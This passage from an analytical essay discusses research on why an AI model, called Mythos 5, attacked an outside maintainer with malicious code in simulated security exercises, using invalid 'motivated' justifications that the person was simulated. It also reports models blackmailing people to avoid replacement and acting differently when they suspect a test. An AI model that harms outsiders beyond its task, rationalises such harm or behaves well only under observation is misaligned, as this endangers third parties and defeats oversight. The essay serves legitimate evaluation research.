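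Järviniemi and colleagues suggest another explanation, that training taught Mythos 5 to judge well when asked a question but had less effect on how it acts in long, difficult tasks. They say they would need details of Anthropic's training to check this. If they are right, the model has no single attitude towards harming strangers for investigators to find. We could say only that the attitude guiding its actions in these replays was not the one its developers intended.

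### Conclusions that suit the task

When Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was part of the simulation, it often gave bad reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification appeared in the model's answers. In 90% of the answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. In 21%, it noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme, so the match was not evidence that the maintainer was simulated. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer could not be an outsider because a real exercise would never authorise an attack on one, which assumes that the exercise had authorised the attack.

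Every invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 also produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that would let it finish its task.

They also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to have caused this. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in each replay. It judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, counted neither way in 6, and supported a link in 1.

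The methods of Ramsey and Savage assume that an agent's credences don't depend on what it would like to be true, and motivated reasoning violates this assumption. Suppose a model's credence that a person is real falls from 0.5 to 0.005 whenever the person stands between it and the flag. The false-belief reading correctly describes the model when it attacks, because the attack follows rationally from a false belief. But giving the model more facts would not reliably help, because it would find new reasons to dismiss them. The fault is in how the model forms beliefs, which is partly driven by its desire to finish the task.

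Another experiment complicates this explanation. The researchers told the models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report back, again with simulated responses. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, whereas the other models often concluded that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5's only task here was to find out the truth, so it may have been sincerely mistaken, whatever first led it to that view. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that it is hard to say what a model should conclude when its investigation takes place in a simulation.

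The same problem affects the replays, because Mythos 5 was in fact interacting with a simulator and would have been correct to suspect that nothing was real. Only 9% of the replays show it considering whether the responses to its actions were simulated, so this suspicion is unlikely to explain attacks in all 25. The researchers left another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, out of their main analysis of the replays because it suspected a simulation so often.

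The replays are strong evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 simply had a false belief that the right information would have corrected. They are moderate evidence that it cared too little about harm to outsiders. They cannot show how much that indifference affected the model's behavior directly and how much it did so by distorting the model's beliefs.

### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

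To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 other simulated security exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the reasons it gave in runs where it did not complete an attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not completing an attack |
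|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Neither of the last two models ever tried to deliver an attack, so an investigator who recorded only actions would have given them the same score. But if their stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might try one in an easier setting, while Opus 5.5 would still refuse.

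GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks therefore reveal little about what it would do to people it believed were real, though its instructions did not cover the targets it attacked.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The newer models did so much more often.

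Good behaviour, like failure, can be explained by what a model wants or by what it believes. A model may leave a stranger alone because it doesn't want to harm people, or because it believes that someone is checking whether it will do harm.

### Comparing runs that the model calls real with runs that it calls a test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tried to measure how much a model's behavior depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. The researchers placed models in fictional companies where a harmful act, such as blackmail, would help a model avoid replacement or achieve its assigned goal. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test before it acted. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs in which it said it was a test.

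Believing in a test may not have caused the model's better behavior. The belief arose in the model rather than being assigned to particular runs by the researchers, so whatever led the model to call the situation a test may also have led it to hold back.

Suppose the model reasons carefully in half of its runs and hastily in the other half. When careful, it says "test" 80% of the time and misbehaves 5% of the time. When hasty, it says "test" 20% of the time and misbehaves 60% of the time. Suppose also that what it says has no effect on what it does. Then:

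Misbehaviour when it says "test" = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%
Misbehaviour when it says "real" = 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 60% = 49%

The model misbehaves three times as often in the runs it calls real, although its belief doesn't affect its behaviour. A model's inclinations could also influence its beliefs. A model already inclined towards blackmail may convince itself of whichever view of the situation makes its plan look sensible, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

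These figures are still useful because they show that the model often chose the harmful act while describing its situation as real. If those descriptions were sincere, this is evidence against the idea that it was only playing along with a fiction. The figures don't show how often it would have misbehaved if it had believed in every run that the situation was real.

### Being told and believing

Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing what to tell the model in each run. But the model may not believe what it is told. A model that suspects a test may expect its testers to assure it that everything is real. If it believes such assurances are as common in tests as in ordinary use, receiving one gives it no reason to revise that suspicion. The stubborn robot likewise had no reason to revise its belief, because it thought the camera image was equally likely wherever the medicine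 was.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also hard to measure. Mythos 5 seldom mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning during the 100 simulated exercises. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what an exercise was for, it described the exercise as at least partly an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted that idea, and a model that suspects a test may ignore the suspicion.

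Anthropic has examined the internal states of a newer model, Mythos 5.2, for signs that suspecting it is being tested affects what it does. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed records of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored how far each record linked awareness of being tested to a particular choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of records met the threshold for such a link, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognises a test might behave better to make a good impression, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake.

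Models can also falsely believe that nothing is real outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This makes sense for judging how dangerous a model is, because a model that easily comes to believe its victims are imaginary can do as much damage as one that doesn't care about them. But to diagnose the cause of the behaviour, testers still need to know which kind of model they have.

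### Implanting beliefs through training

Researchers can also try to change a model's beliefs by training it. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write documents that treated a chosen claim as true. They then trained the target model on these documents as if they were more of its original training text. On a range of measures, the trained models behaved as if they believed the claims, including false ones, except for the most implausible.

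*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposed three tests of how deeply a model holds an implanted belief. The first was whether the model used the claim in related problems, such as estimates that depended on it only after several steps of reasoning. The second was whether the belief survived when someone challenged it or asked the model to scrutinise it. The third used probes to check whether the model represented the claim internally in the same way as things it had learned normally. Neither stating the claim in a prompt nor editing the network directly produced a deep belief, but training on documents often did. However, beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

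These results leave open the possibility that a false belief explains Mythos 5's behavior in the AISI replays. The clarifications were a kind of prompt, so the model may have been able to repeat them when asked without relying on them in its plans. But the explicit ban was in the same summary and usually changed what the model did, which is evidence against this explanation.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) used documents to implant a belief about being tested. The documents stated that the model adds type hints, which are notes about the kinds of data a program uses, during evaluation but not in ordinary use, and that a certain cue always indicates an evaluation. After further training to reinforce the habit, the model added more type hints when it seemed to be under evaluation. The researchers then altered its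 internal activations, which made it act as though it were in ordinary use even with the cue present. Because they changed the activations directly, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of what the model said. But the habit was harmless and the researchers had created it, so the method may work less well on suspicions that a model develops by itself.

Nobody has yet reported using implanted beliefs to diagnose the Mythos 5 attack, but researchers could train one copy of the model on documents saying that the people it meets online during security exercises are real, and another on documents saying that the designers control everyone it meets. They could then resume the same attack with both copies. If only the second continued, the attack would have depended on the original model's belief. If both continued, and the tests of depth showed that the first copy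 had acquired its belief, the wrong-goal reading would be much stronger than it is now.

The researchers would also have to make sure the documents changed only the model's beliefs. Text about real people online could easily describe what happens to victims of attacks, and training on it might make the model care more about the victims. The model would then stop attacking because its goal had changed, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it had only lacked information. To guard against this, they could keep the documents strictly factual and check that both copies still made the same choices in unrelated situations where someone might get hurt.
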